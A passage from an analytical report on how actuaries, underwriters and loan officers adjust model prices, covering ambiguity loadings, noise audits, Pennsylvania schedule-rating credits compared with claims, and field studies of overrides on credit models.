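| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, but vagueness clearly raised prices more when a loss was less likely. For independent breakdowns, it more than quadrupled the price at the lowest probability and raised it by a quarter at the highest. In their earlier experiments, reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Hogarth and Kunreuther also found that aversion to vagueness faded as the probability of a loss rose.

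The loading was largest when all the computers would fail together. An actuary who charges $11.11 for a 1% risk prices it as if the chance were 11%. The courier's self-driving vans pose a similar problem, since one software fault could stop the whole fleet.

Some actuaries wrote their working on the questionnaire. One of them priced two versions of a possible $100,000 loss, each with a 35% chance of happening. When the experts agreed, the actuary multiplied $100,000 by 0.35 and quoted $35,000. When they disagreed, the actuary multiplied the $35,000 by 1.25, labelled this a "Conf factor" (presumably for confidence), and quoted $43,750.

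Seventy actuaries explained their reasoning. Twenty quoted the expected loss unchanged, 15 applied a factor like the one above, and five added a multiple of the standard deviation. The other 30 calculated the expected loss and then quoted a higher price without explaining the difference, which in an insurer's files would be an override with no written reason.

Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, receiving 171 questionnaires from 43 companies. One scenario concerned the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals, with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000, and the average responses imply these premiums:

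| What the underwriter knew | Premium |
|---|---|
| Probability and size of loss both clear | $17,500 |
| Size of loss uncertain | $24,400 |
| Probability vague | $27,000 |
| Both uncertain | $32,300 |

Underwriters raised the premium for the tank by 84% when both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. The increase was about 50% for an earthquake and 70% for an unnamed peril with the same figures. However, even when the tank's probability and size of loss were clear, they charged 75% more than the expected loss. They had been instructed to leave out expenses and profit, so a large part of what they added had nothing to do with vagueness. Only 19% of the questionnaires came back, so these underwriters may not be typical.

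The response rate was even lower among reinsurers, at 9%, so the researchers added interviews. Reinsurers said they would tend to refuse a risk at any price if they might be missing an important fact. If the risk was merely unfamiliar, or experts disagreed about its probability, they would probably insure it but might charge more. An underwriter who took the same approach might refuse to insure a courier company that didn't say how its vans were driven, but insure one that disclosed that its vans were self-driving, at a higher price.

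### A smaller effect in a later experiment

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether insurers worry more when experts disagree than when they share a vague estimate. Of the 80 participants, all of whom worked for American insurers, 52 were actuaries and only three were underwriters. Each priced cover for homes at risk of fire, flood or hurricane, where severe damage would cost $100,000 per home.

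Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities. They agreed on 1% a year, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%. The average premium for a one-year policy was $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1%. It was 25% higher, at $1,596, when they agreed on the range, and 30% higher, at $1,668, when they disagreed.

Arithmetic may explain most of this. The researchers chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, the square root of their product. But an insurer who took the ordinary average would get 1.25%, which raises expected claims from $1,000 to $1,250. Measured against $1,250, the premium for the range was 28% above expected claims, the same as for the agreed 1%, and the premium for the disagreement was 33% above. The researchers tried to check for this, but they put the ordinary average at $1,125 instead of $1,250.

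The earlier surveys avoid this problem by giving people the same best estimate in the clear and vague versions, so they are better evidence that professionals charge for vagueness itself.

Cabantous and colleagues' participants charged slightly more for conflicting estimates than for a shared range, but chance could explain the difference. For fire, they charged less for conflicting estimates ($1,479) than for a shared range ($1,614). Twenty-three of the 80 participants added no loading for either kind of uncertainty, charging no more than they did for the agreed probability.

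### Whether a loading corrects the price

A loading always raises the price, so it can correct a price that is too low but worsens one that is too high. The actuary who raised the price from $35,000 to $43,750 got closer to the right price only if the true chance of a loss was above about 39.4%.

Two customers may both look like 35% risks when their true chances of a $100,000 loss are 25% and 45%. At a price of $35,000, the insurer overcharges the first by $10,000 and undercharges the second by $10,000. If a loading raises the price to $43,750, it overcharges the first by $18,750 and undercharges the second by $1,250. The total mispricing is still $20,000 because the loading adds the same amount to both prices.

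The loading does protect the insurer, though. The first customer can probably find a cheaper quote elsewhere, and the insurer then loses $1,250 on the second customer instead of $10,000. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite work by Mumpower that justifies a loading in this way, as a defence against the winner's curse.

Another justification is that a vague probability makes a portfolio's total claims less predictable. If the estimate is too low, it is too low for every policy, so the errors don't average out. But this can't explain the largest loadings in the warranty survey, which were for the case where either all the computers fail or none do. The insurer then faces in effect a single risk, and if the experts' estimates average 1%, the chance of paying for every repair is 1%, whether or not the experts agree. The standard economic theory of choice under risk therefore predicts no ambiguity loading,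 but the actuaries raised their price ninefold.

They seem to have worried about more than expected claims. One actuary, discussing a warranty of this kind, mentioned the risk of ruin, a large hit to earnings, and the reactions of directors, shareholders, regulators and the trade press. These are reasonable concerns for a company, but when a price includes them, it is hard to infer the underwriter's estimate of the true probability from it.

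An insurer can also charge twice for the same vagueness. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an underwriter may not know that the actuary has already added a loading for it. If each adds 25%, the customer pays 56% more. They suggest that actuaries tell underwriters what they have added, and that underwriters record their own adjustments separately.

### Different prices for the same file

In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. He calls this kind of experiment a noise audit. It measures noise, the unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and can do so without anyone knowing the right answer.

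The cases were realistic. In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes them as policies to insure financial firms against fraud, the kind of work these specialists did every day. Each underwriter read the files and set a premium. For each pair of underwriters, noise is the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the noise is 50%.

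Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that nobody would expect two underwriters to give exactly the same figure for a complex case. Executives at one insurance company expected a difference of about 10%. The median difference between its underwriters was 55%, according to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. With a gap that size, one underwriter might charge $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same policy.

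The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim, had a median difference of 43%. Insurers fit rating models to past payments, so some of this noise ends up in the models' data too.

One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the customers lost to high quotes and the losses on low ones. The figure was not measured from claims.

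*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article that came out before the book, describes audits at two unnamed financial companies. Managers wrote the cases, and all the staff worked on them on the same day, without knowing that the study was about consistency. Their judgments differed by an average of 48% among about 70 professionals at one company and 60% among about 50 at the other. Those with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much, by 46% and 62%. One of the companies may be the insurer in the book, so the two accounts may not be independent.

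The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, disputes what the audit means. He argues that nobody knows the correct premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has ended, and that there is no reason to treat the average judgement as the truth. An underwriter also has to think about competitors and clients, and Kay sees differences of opinion as one way a market learns.

Kay is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Some of the underwriters may also have had different commercial aims when they set a premium. But if two underwriters at the same company estimate expected claims from the same file and reach different figures, at least one of them must be wrong. The market can learn from differences between competing insurers, because those that price badly lose money. An insurer can learn from differences between its own underwriters only if it notices them, and these executives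 were unaware of them.

The audit's main limitation here is that it used ordinary files. Underwriters could disagree more about a courier with self-driving vans, since they would have no similar cases to draw on. They could also disagree less if they all started from the same technical price and made small adjustments, but then their prices would share more of the model's error.

### Optimism and other biases

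Underwriters can err in the same direction. In *So, You Think You Can Underwrite?*, an article for Australia's Actuaries Institute, Pui and Feddersen report that underwriters tend to underestimate the chance of extreme events. For example, an underwriter might give a customer too much credit for flood defences that have never been tested by a flood.

This seems to conflict with the surveys, in which professionals charged extra for uncertain risks. The results may differ because the surveys supplied a probability, whereas working underwriters often have to estimate it. If an underwriter estimates a 1% risk at 0.5% and then adds a 50% loading for uncertainty, the price is still 25% too low.

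Pui and Feddersen also cite earlier research showing that underwriters often don't know whether their own past prices were too high or too low. They warn that someone reviewing a referral, who starts from a model's output and a colleague's adjustment, may give too much weight to whatever is prominent in the file and then look for evidence that supports an existing view. A second reviewer's approval of an override may therefore be less independent than it appears.

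They also measured noise. Underwriters expected an average colleague's price to differ from theirs by 27%, but the actual difference was 79%. This supports Kahneman's result, though the article doesn't give the number of underwriters or cases, or the date of the survey. It also bases its list of biases partly on the experience of its two authors, who have both worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The study combined realistic cases with performance records and comparisons between colleagues. It also scored the sentiment of underwriters' written comments, but used software trained on Twitter posts, which are not much like underwriters' notes on subjects such as flood defences. The article links optimism to worse underwriting results but doesn't give the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much an insurer would gain by correcting the optimism.

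### Averaging several judgements

Noise can remove much of the protection that the loading is meant to provide. Suppose the technical price of an unfamiliar risk is $10,000 and underwriters add 50% for vagueness on average. If two typical underwriters differ by 55%, as in the audit, one might charge $10,875, a 9% surcharge, and the other $19,125, a 91% surcharge. If they work for competing insurers, the customer will probably take the lower quote, and most of the protection will be lost.

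An insurer could reduce this variation by having several underwriters price the file separately and charging the average. If their errors are independent, the typical gap between two such averages shrinks with the square root of the number of underwriters in each, so averages of four would differ by roughly 27%. Reaching the 10% that executives expected would take about 30 underwriters per file, which might be justified for a large risk such as a satellite but not for a routine one such as a van.

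Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Kahneman explains the distinction to McKinsey Quarterly with people's estimates of how long a kitchen renovation will take, where bias is the average error and noise is the variability. If b is the shared error, σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors, and n underwriters make independent estimates, the typical error of their average is

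√(b² + σ²/n).

If underwriters have a shared error of $6,000 and individual errors of $8,000, one underwriter's price has a typical error of $10,000. Averaging four underwriters' prices reduces this to about $7,200, but adding more underwriters cannot reduce it below the shared $6,000. For example, ten underwriters who all read a form that omits the self-driving vans will produce a consistent price for ordinary vans.

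Some kinds of noise are easier to remove than others. The book distinguishes level noise, where some people's judgements are generally higher than others', from pattern noise, where people react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise, where the same person judges the same case differently on another day. An insurer could find level noise by giving all its underwriters the same test files. Before asking whoever charges the most to lower their prices, it should compare all the underwriters' past prices with claims, because the highest prices may be the only accurate ones.

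A formula removes noise altogether. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule", which gives equal weight to perhaps six to eight obviously relevant features and needs no outcome data. That could suit a new kind of cover, for which an insurer has no claims data. But the rule only ranks customers from safer to riskier. Someone still has to decide how much the average customer should pay, and for an unfamiliar risk that decision may be the largest source of error.

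Arnold Kling argues in Econlib that reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines, and that computers will do this better. For familiar risks, that is a good argument for leaving the model's price alone. But the regression tree in the earlier example would charge the $2 billion firm a third of the right price every time, without any noise. Kahneman and colleagues would let managers override an algorithm in clear-cut cases. With an unfamiliar submission, managers may see clearly that the model doesn't apply and still not know the right price.

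## Insurers' own records: did discretionary adjustments match later claims?

Insurers' records link underwriters' adjustments to the claims that followed, which experiments with invented risks can't do. In the largest set, from Pennsylvania, underwriters gave discounts averaging 24% to employers whose later claims justified a discount of about 1%. Their surcharges were much closer to what later claims justified. Records from an Israeli truck insurer suggest that underwriters gave too much weight to last year's claims. A small American case suggests that underwriters know relevant things that aren't in a model.

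None of these sources isolates risks outside a model's training population. Nearly all the policies cover ordinary employers and vehicles, so the records are evidence about how people use discretion in general.

### Discounts and surcharges in Pennsylvania

Workers' compensation insurance pays the medical costs and lost wages of employees injured at work. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau (PCRB), a nonprofit that collects insurers' data, publishes a loss cost, or expected claims cost, for each class of employer. The PCRB defines an employer's standard premium as payroll or another measure of exposure, multiplied by the loss cost and, if the employer has one, its experience factor. The insurer can then apply a schedule credit or debit.

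PCRB's *Schedule Rating 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) compares these adjustments with claims for policy years 2006 to 2022. The average credit was 24%, but claims supported an average of about 1%. In the last two years, the average credit exceeded 26%. Debits were generally 20% to 25%, close to what claims supported.

PCRB calls the adjustment that claims would have supported the "indicated" credit or debit. To find it, PCRB works out what premium would have given the adjusted employers the same loss ratio as employers without any schedule adjustment. If S is the adjusted group's standard premium, L its claims and R the loss ratio of the unadjusted employers, that premium is L / R, and

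indicated credit = 1 − L / (R × S).

A negative result is an indicated debit. The previous edition, PCRB's *Schedule Rating Analysis of Experience* (2024), gives these totals for 2006 to 2021:

| | Employers with a credit | Employers with a debit | No schedule adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 932,394 | 361,160 | 2,715,116 |
| Standard premium | $23.01 billion | $4.54 billion | $18.18 billion |
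| Premium after adjustment | $17.44 billion | $5.50 billion | $18.18 billion |
| Claims | $11.39 billion | $2.83 billion | $9.08 billion |
| Loss ratio | 65.3% | 51.4% | 49.9% |
| Average adjustment | 24.2% credit | 21.1% debit | None |
| Indicated adjustment | 0.8% credit | 24.5% debit | None |

For employers with a credit, a premium of about $22.8 billion would have given the same loss ratio as employers without schedule rating ($11.39 billion in losses / 0.499). That is only $0.2 billion below their standard premium, but underwriters took off $5.6 billion. On a standard premium of $100, the average credit leaves $76 when about $99 was needed, so the loss ratio is about 30% higher than that of employers without schedule rating (99 / 76 = 1.30).

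PCRB concludes that insurers largely picked the right businesses for credits and debits but made the credits too big. Its totals support the choice of businesses for debits, but not for credits. Claims were 62.2% of standard premium for employers with debits and 49.9% for those with neither, so underwriters did recognise worse risks. But the figure for employers with credits was 49.5%, so on average they were almost identical to employers with neither.

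The two kinds of adjustment together also overshot. Per dollar of standard premium, employers with debits had 26% more claims than employers with credits but paid 60% more. Without any adjustments, employers with debits would have paid too little relative to those with credits, by a factor of 1.26, but with the adjustments they paid too much, by a factor of 1.27. The adjustments were slightly more than twice the right size on a ratio scale, so they slightly increased the mispricing between the two groups.

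These are group averages, so they can't show whether underwriters gave the largest credits to the safest employers, which would have improved some individual prices.

### Results for individual years

The yearly exhibits show how little the credits responded to claims:

| Policy year | Average credit | Indicated adjustment for employers with credits | Average debit | Indicated debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
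| 2006 | 23.9% | 8.8% credit | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| 2007 | 23.4% | 3.2% credit | 16.8% | 49.3% |
| 2010 | 23.9% | 6.4% credit | 17.3% | 30.5% |
| 2012 | 23.4% | 17.2% credit | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| 2014 | 24.4% | 2.0% debit | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| 2016 | 24.2% | 12.9% debit | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| 2018 | 24.6% | 5.5% debit | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 25.7% | 10.9% debit | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| 2021 | 26.7% | 7.3% debit | 24.4% | 20.9% |

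Judging by their claims, the employers with discounts should have paid a surcharge in every year from 2014 to 2021, yet their average discount rose. Their loss ratio exceeded that of employers with no adjustment by 8% in 2012 and by 49% in 2020.

Slow claims can't fully explain this. According to PCRB's *2025 Pennsylvania State of the Line* (2026), insurers have closed about 86% of claims for lost wages by the second report on a policy, so the results for 2014 should have been fairly clear well before 2021.

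The debits look less precise in individual years than on average. Underwriters' average debit stayed between 16% and 25%, while the indicated debit ranged from 13% to 49%. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because the group with debits is small. In 2007 it had 7,266 policies and $97 million of claims, and a few very serious injuries could have changed the total substantially.

Credits also spread to more and smaller employers. In 2006, 35,854 policies had a credit, and their average standard premium was $44,980. By 2021, 68,800 policies had one, and their average standard premium was $16,092. If underwriters had given credits to the safest employers first and then to less safe ones, the average credit should have shrunk as the group grew.

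### Tighter limits on discretion

New York allows much smaller adjustments. NYCIRB's *Schedule Rating Program Report* (2022), from the state's workers' compensation rating board, describes a programme that began in 2015 and caps the total credit or debit at 5%. Underwriters can adjust by up to 2% for each of seven categories, including management, safety devices and the condition of the premises.

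Between 2015 and 2020, the share of eligible policies with an adjustment rose from 2.9% to 14.9%. About 69% of the adjusted policies received a credit. The average credit was 4.7% and the average debit 4.5%, so underwriters who made an adjustment usually went almost to the 5% limit. Because the limit is so small, underwriters in effect choose only whether to raise or lower the premium.

NYCIRB gives no loss ratios, so we can't tell from its figures whether the adjustments went in the right direction. The cap limits both the harm from wrong adjustments and the benefit of correct ones. An undeserved credit of 4.7% raises the expected loss ratio by about 5%, compared with 32% for an undeserved credit of Pennsylvania's average size. If an employer deserves a 25% surcharge, the maximum debit covers only a fifth of it.

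An insurer can also restrict how underwriters reach an adjustment. *The Prognostic Value of Schedule Rating*, an early Casualty Actuarial Society paper by Young, tested a schedule with fixed charges and credits for physical hazards in a plant. For 35 of 60 employers, the schedule came closer than the manual rate to the claims in the employer's experience-rating record, leaving out the excess part of the largest claims. If the two were equally good, the schedule would do at least that well about 12% of the time. Those claims had already happened, so the test didn't show how well the schedule predicted later ones. Even under this itemised schedule, credits outweighed charges, and total premium was 4.3% lower than under the manual rate.

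### Competition, selection or poor judgement

An underwriter might give a 24% credit to keep a customer, knowing that the employer is no safer than average. Pennsylvania's steady credits fit this explanation, since a market discount need not follow the claims of the employers who receive it. The California Department of Insurance reports that in 2017 insurers charged an average of $2.46 per $100 of payroll for workers' compensation, about 25% below the average filed rate of $3.28, and attributes the difference to schedule rating and other credits. Most of a discount that large across a whole market can't be a judgement about individual employers.

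Insurers may also raise list prices in advance to offset the discounts. Bret Shroyer, an actuary at the vendor Valen Analytics, says in Actuarial Review's *Pricing Adjustment* that earlier in his career the usual aim was to build a margin into the price because underwriters would cut it. If an actuary expects a 20% credit and raises the technical price by 25%, the discounted price will equal the original. The credit then removes a margin unrelated to the customer's risk.

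PCRB's method can't detect such a margin. Each insurer multiplies PCRB's loss costs by its own factor to cover expenses and profit, and the comparison leaves that factor out. Suppose one insurer uses a multiplier of 1.60 and gives a 24% credit, while another uses 1.22 and gives none. Both charge about 1.22 times the loss cost, but PCRB's figures show the first insurer's customer paying 24% less. The average multiplier in Pennsylvania rose from 1.32 to 1.64 over the 24 policy years in PCRB's market report, enough to offset large discounts. If the insurers with high multipliers also gave most of the credits, actual prices were closer to claims than the exhibits suggest.

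Underwriters don't choose employers for adjustment at random, so differences in firm size and kinds of claim could distort the comparison. The average standard premium was $24,674 for employers with credits and $6,698 for those without an adjustment, so the benchmark consists mostly of much smaller firms. Employers with credits also had about 20% more claims per dollar of standard premium than unadjusted employers, but their average claim cost about 17% less.

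A second Pennsylvania programme gives some idea of how much this matters. Employers with a certified safety committee get a flat 5% credit, which underwriters can't change. These employers are also large, with an average premium of $94,500. PCRB's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) applies the same method to them and finds an indicated debit of 2%, so the credit was 7 points too generous. Large employers with a discount can therefore look underpriced even when no underwriter has misjudged them, but this 7-point gap is much smaller than the 23-point gap for schedule credits.

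The other distortion comes from customers who leave. Employers tend to accept credits that are too generous and look elsewhere when their credit is too small. In the earlier simulation of ten competing insurers, pricing errors of 10% raised the loss ratio by 18% through the winner's curse alone. A similar effect could explain much of Pennsylvania's 30% if employers with credits shop around more than other employers.

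Debits can look more accurate than they were if overcharged firms leave the insurer. Suppose an underwriter applies a 25% debit to 100 similar firms, of which 50 deserve it and 50 deserve none. If 40 of the overcharged firms leave, claims on the remaining 60 will support an average debit of about 21%, which is close to 25% even though half the original decisions were wrong.

Poor judgement probably played some part as well. For example, underwriters may have counted the same fact twice. A Pennsylvania employer with a good claims record may already have an experience factor of 0.80 in its standard premium. An underwriter who sees that record and takes off another 20% cuts the price to 64% of the class rate. Under state rules, insurers are not supposed to do this, and PCRB warned that the risk of double counting would grow after a 2024 change brought more small businesses into experience rating.

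Competition seems the most likely reason for the size of the credits, but the records can't confirm this because they list only a percentage for each policy. The underwriter's motive matters if the insurer wants to know whether its underwriters can judge risk. It matters less for identifying mispricing, because a credit that takes the price below what expected claims justify counts as mispricing even if the underwriter gave it deliberately.

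### Judgement inside an Israeli truck insurer

An insurer's prices don't reliably show what its staff believe, because prices also depend on what customers will accept. *Behavioral Professionals* (Rubinstein, 2023) avoids this problem by using internal documents from one of Israel's largest insurers of commercial vehicles. The company sold about 175,000 policies to more than 13,000 customers between 2013 and 2020. These were property damage policies, mostly for trucks. No regulator limited the company's prices or its right to refuse a customer.

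Each month, an analytical team graded policies that were about to expire and sent the grades to the underwriters. "Go" meant renewing at the same percentage of the vehicle's value, and "No Go" meant changing the terms or refusing to renew. Of 14,288 grades, 87% were "Go". For the rest, the team recommended withdrawing comprehensive cover in 44% of cases, a higher deductible in 35% and a higher price in 21%.

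The prices took too little account of a truck's age. Over a truck's first ten years, its annual claims cost as a share of its value rose by more than 5 percentage points, while its premium as a share of value rose by less than 1 point. Trucks lose value faster than they become cheaper to repair. Those at least six years old were worth 47% less than the average truck in the sample, but their average claims cost was only 14% lower. The insurer made its profit on new trucks and lost money on old ones. The grades hardly changed with age until a truck was eight years old, when the team became much more likely to recommend a change or refusal.

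Staff also paid attention to the wrong part of a customer's record. The customer's loss ratio over all past years predicted later claims, and once Rubinstein controlled for it, last year's loss ratio added nothing. Yet prices responded to last year's loss ratio and not to the longer record, and the grades gave last year extra weight even for customers with at least five years of history.

This matters most for owners of a single truck. An owner with an expected loss ratio of 70% is profitable for the insurer, but by Rubinstein's estimate has an 11% chance of a loss ratio of 200% or more in any one year. The insurer's grading implies a refusal at that level. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such year in five is about 44%. A credibility formula would give a single bad year much less weight than this grading does.

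A simple model would have ranked these customers better. Rubinstein fitted a regression to policies from 2014 to 2018, using vehicle characteristics and the long-run loss ratio, then sorted the 2019 and 2020 policies into 25 groups by its predictions. Predicted and actual costs matched almost one to one across the groups. The premiums varied much less than the costs.

The pattern was similar among customers with fewer than five vehicles, so averaging old and new trucks within a fleet probably doesn't explain the flat prices. Flat prices may have helped the insurer by keeping customers from shopping around. Any price increase, however small, reduced renewals as much as an extra 0.4 points of premium would have. Rubinstein's model of the market accounts for this effect and still implies that the insurer should have charged more for old trucks instead of refusing them. For an average truck owner,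 the model estimates that the insurer lost 7% of profit by mishandling vehicle age and 16% by mishandling claims. Both estimates assume that rivals would not have changed their prices.

Rubinstein used a broker's quotation system to request competitors' prices for 2,041 combinations of truck model, value and year. Two of the three main competitors also charged nearly the same percentage for trucks of every age. The third charged more for older trucks but would not quote for a new customer with a claim in the previous year. No insurer would quote for a new customer with two claims in three years. Competition had evidently not removed the error, and an underwriter who checked a price against the market would have found support for it.

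During the study, Rubinstein showed the managers how little their prices rose with a truck's age. In the two years before that, the premium had risen by less than 0.2 points over a truck's first ten years. Afterwards it rose by about 0.5 points, but for trucks aged eight and over it was still about 1 point too low. The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the change, but the timing suggests that the managers had not known about the problem and partly corrected it once they learned of it.

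People produced these grades, and the insurer had no model's price for each truck to compare them with, so the grades aren't overrides. The trucks were also familiar, which is why a simple regression worked so well. Reacting to recent claims could do more harm with an unfamiliar risk, which may have only one year of claims history. An insurer that refused the courier with self-driving vans after one bad accident would also stop collecting the data it needed to price the next such courier.

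### Combining an underwriter's score with a model's

One case from 2015 compares underwriters, a model and a mixture of the two on the same policies. Valen Analytics, which sells predictive models to insurers, had both the underwriters and a model score an insurer's policies, then compared the scores with actual loss ratios. Carrier Management reports the results that Shroyer presented:

| Score | Best group's loss ratio | Worst group's loss ratio | Difference |
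|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 20% below average | 50% above average | 70 points |
| Model | 50% below average | 75% above average | 125 points |
| Average of the two | 75% below average | 120% above average | 195 points |

The underwriters did worse than the model, but averaging their scores with the model's separated good risks from bad ones much better than the model did alone. The underwriters must have had information that the model lacked. That is encouraging for unfamiliar risks, where the missing information is often in a covering letter or a conversation with the broker.

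It is a single case from a vendor with a product to sell, and the published accounts leave out the number of policies and how Valen chose the insurer. The improvement is also suspiciously large. If the two scores were uncorrelated and loss ratios rose in a straight line with each, averaging the scores would give a difference of about (70 + 125) / √2 = 138 points. A difference of 195 would require a correlation of about −0.5, meaning that underwriters tended to give good scores to customers who scored badly on the model.

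Selection could produce a negative correlation between the model's ratings and the underwriters'. If the insurer accepted customers with bad model scores only when an underwriter strongly approved, its portfolio would contain few customers whom both rated poorly. Chance could also have exaggerated the result, since loss ratios in the best and worst groups can depend on a handful of claims. Underwriters may well add information, but an insurer shouldn't expect an improvement of this size.

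Averaging also gives the underwriter half the weight on every policy, whereas an override usually gives the underwriter all the weight on a few. A score ranks customers but doesn't set a price, so an underwriter could correctly rank the courier with self-driving vans among the riskiest tenth and still charge half of what its claims would justify.

Valen also ran a workshop in which underwriters made the same mistake as the Israeli insurer. One team saw that a group of employers had a two-year loss ratio half that of any other group, and cut prices for that group to attract more employers like them. The group's loss ratio then went up. Its earlier result had been mostly luck, and the team had accepted lower premiums to insure more employers who were ordinary risks.

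### The dataset that would answer the question

To build a useful dataset, an insurer would first record, at the time of each quote, how far the submission lay from the model's training data. If it waited for the claims, it would be tempted to label the unexpectedly expensive submissions unfamiliar and overlook the unexpectedly cheap ones. It would also need to record the model version, since a coastal house stops being unfamiliar once the insurer has refitted the model with a few thousand of them.

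The insurer could add this record to the exception log described earlier, which separates the underwriter's view of the risk from any discount for competition. Pennsylvania's exhibits don't separate the two. With both the model's and the underwriter's estimates for a policy, the insurer could compare each with later claims, and wouldn't have to compare customers who received an adjustment with customers who didn't.

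The log would still contain no claims for submissions that underwriters refused. The insurer could accept a small random share of these submissions with a low limit on cover, to keep any single claim small. To find out how an override changes which customers buy, it could randomly charge either the technical price or the underwriter's, as lenders have done in randomised trials. Filed rating plans may forbid this in some markets, because two identical customers would pay different prices.

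A single insurer would probably need decades to collect enough claims to test its underwriters' adjustments. Suppose it receives 10,000 submissions a year, of which 200 are unfamiliar, and a third of those 200 customers buy. At an average of 0.05 claims per policy, they would make about 3.3 claims a year. If the underwriters' estimates are correct and 30% above the model's, the insurer needs enough policies for the model to predict about 95 claims before it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 28 years.

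Ten insurers of that size could do it by pooling about three years of policies, plus the time the claims take to develop. Rating bureaus already pool insurers' records. In New York, insurers report schedule credits and debits under separate statistical codes, and a bureau could add a code for submissions outside the training population. The insurers would first have to agree on what counts as outside it, because self-driving vans may be in one company's training data but not another's.

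## Field studies of price and credit overrides outside insurance

Lending is the closest to insurance among the businesses with good data on overrides. A lender sets a price before it knows what a customer will cost, and its staff often adjust the score or interest rate a model produces. Lenders learn how a price worked out sooner than insurers do, because borrowers start to miss payments within months, while a liability claim can take years to arrive. Retailers learn even sooner, because a new price changes sales the same week. Some lenders and retailers have also used random assignment to decide when staff may override the model.

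Field studies of overrides outside insurance have conflicting results. Suppliers with more freedom to adjust a credit model had fewer late payments, but a car lender made more money when software replaced its underwriters. Overrides seem to help mainly when the person knows something about the customer that the model doesn't. None of the studies separately analyzed cases outside a model's training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about overrides on unfamiliar insurance risks.

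### A slider for trade lenders

Suppliers act as lenders when they let business customers pay weeks after delivery. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with 428 suppliers that subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a firm will pay late and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider and changed nothing for the other half. The slider let suppliers raise or lower the recommended limit, and Credit2B told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information".

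Many suppliers could already depart from the recommendation, sometimes with a manager's approval, so the trial compared more discretion with less. After the slider was introduced, the gap between actual lending and the recommended limit grew by 18% more among the suppliers that had it. They didn't lend more in total, but they moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The benefit came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with accounts.

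The slider led to worse payment records among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider saw a 68% larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. An underwriter makes the same trade when giving a discount to keep a broker happy.

The trial was short, and the researchers counted a bill that was one day late as a default. They didn't register their subgroups in advance, although they chose them from established theory. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

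They also point out that suppliers adjusted the same customer's credit limit by very different amounts, and take this as a sign that suppliers had private information. The differences could equally be noise, like those between underwriters who priced the same file. Better evidence of private information is that suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most.

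### Loan officers with the final decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans from 2024 at a small-business lender in China. An AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. One of 24 officers, assigned at random, then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officer can change any part of the model's recommendation.

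The lender had let the AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought people back partly because a new cap on interest rates kept the AI from charging enough for high risks, and partly because it wanted a broader range of customers. An insurer that starts to accept coastal houses also takes on new kinds of customer, but the study doesn't report separate results for the lender's new customers.

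Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The second figure is hypothetical because the lender always followed the officer. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of these loans, and the researchers assumed the lender would instead have lent that money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate.

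Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of good judgement by the officers. They lent 27% more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates, and the larger loans account for most of the extra profit. As a share of the average credit line, profit was about 8.1% under the officers and 9.5% under the AI. The lender almost always recovered its principal, so in this sample a larger loan nearly always earned more. An insurer could similarly appear to have good judgement if it sold more cover in a year without large claims.

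The differences between loans are more informative. The officers reduced profit on about 43% of them, and some circumstances made this more likely. The table gives the change in an officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount lent:

| Circumstance | Change in contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded that the family would support the borrower | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
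| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 |
| Officer lagged behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |

Officers did better when they had learned something in the interview that the AI couldn't easily collect, and worse when they had a reason to be lenient or when the borrower had several debts to weigh against one another. The harmful circumstances had larger effects than the helpful ones. These are correlations, but borrowers met officers from their home town largely by chance, which makes the home-town result more convincing.

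### Verification at LendingClub

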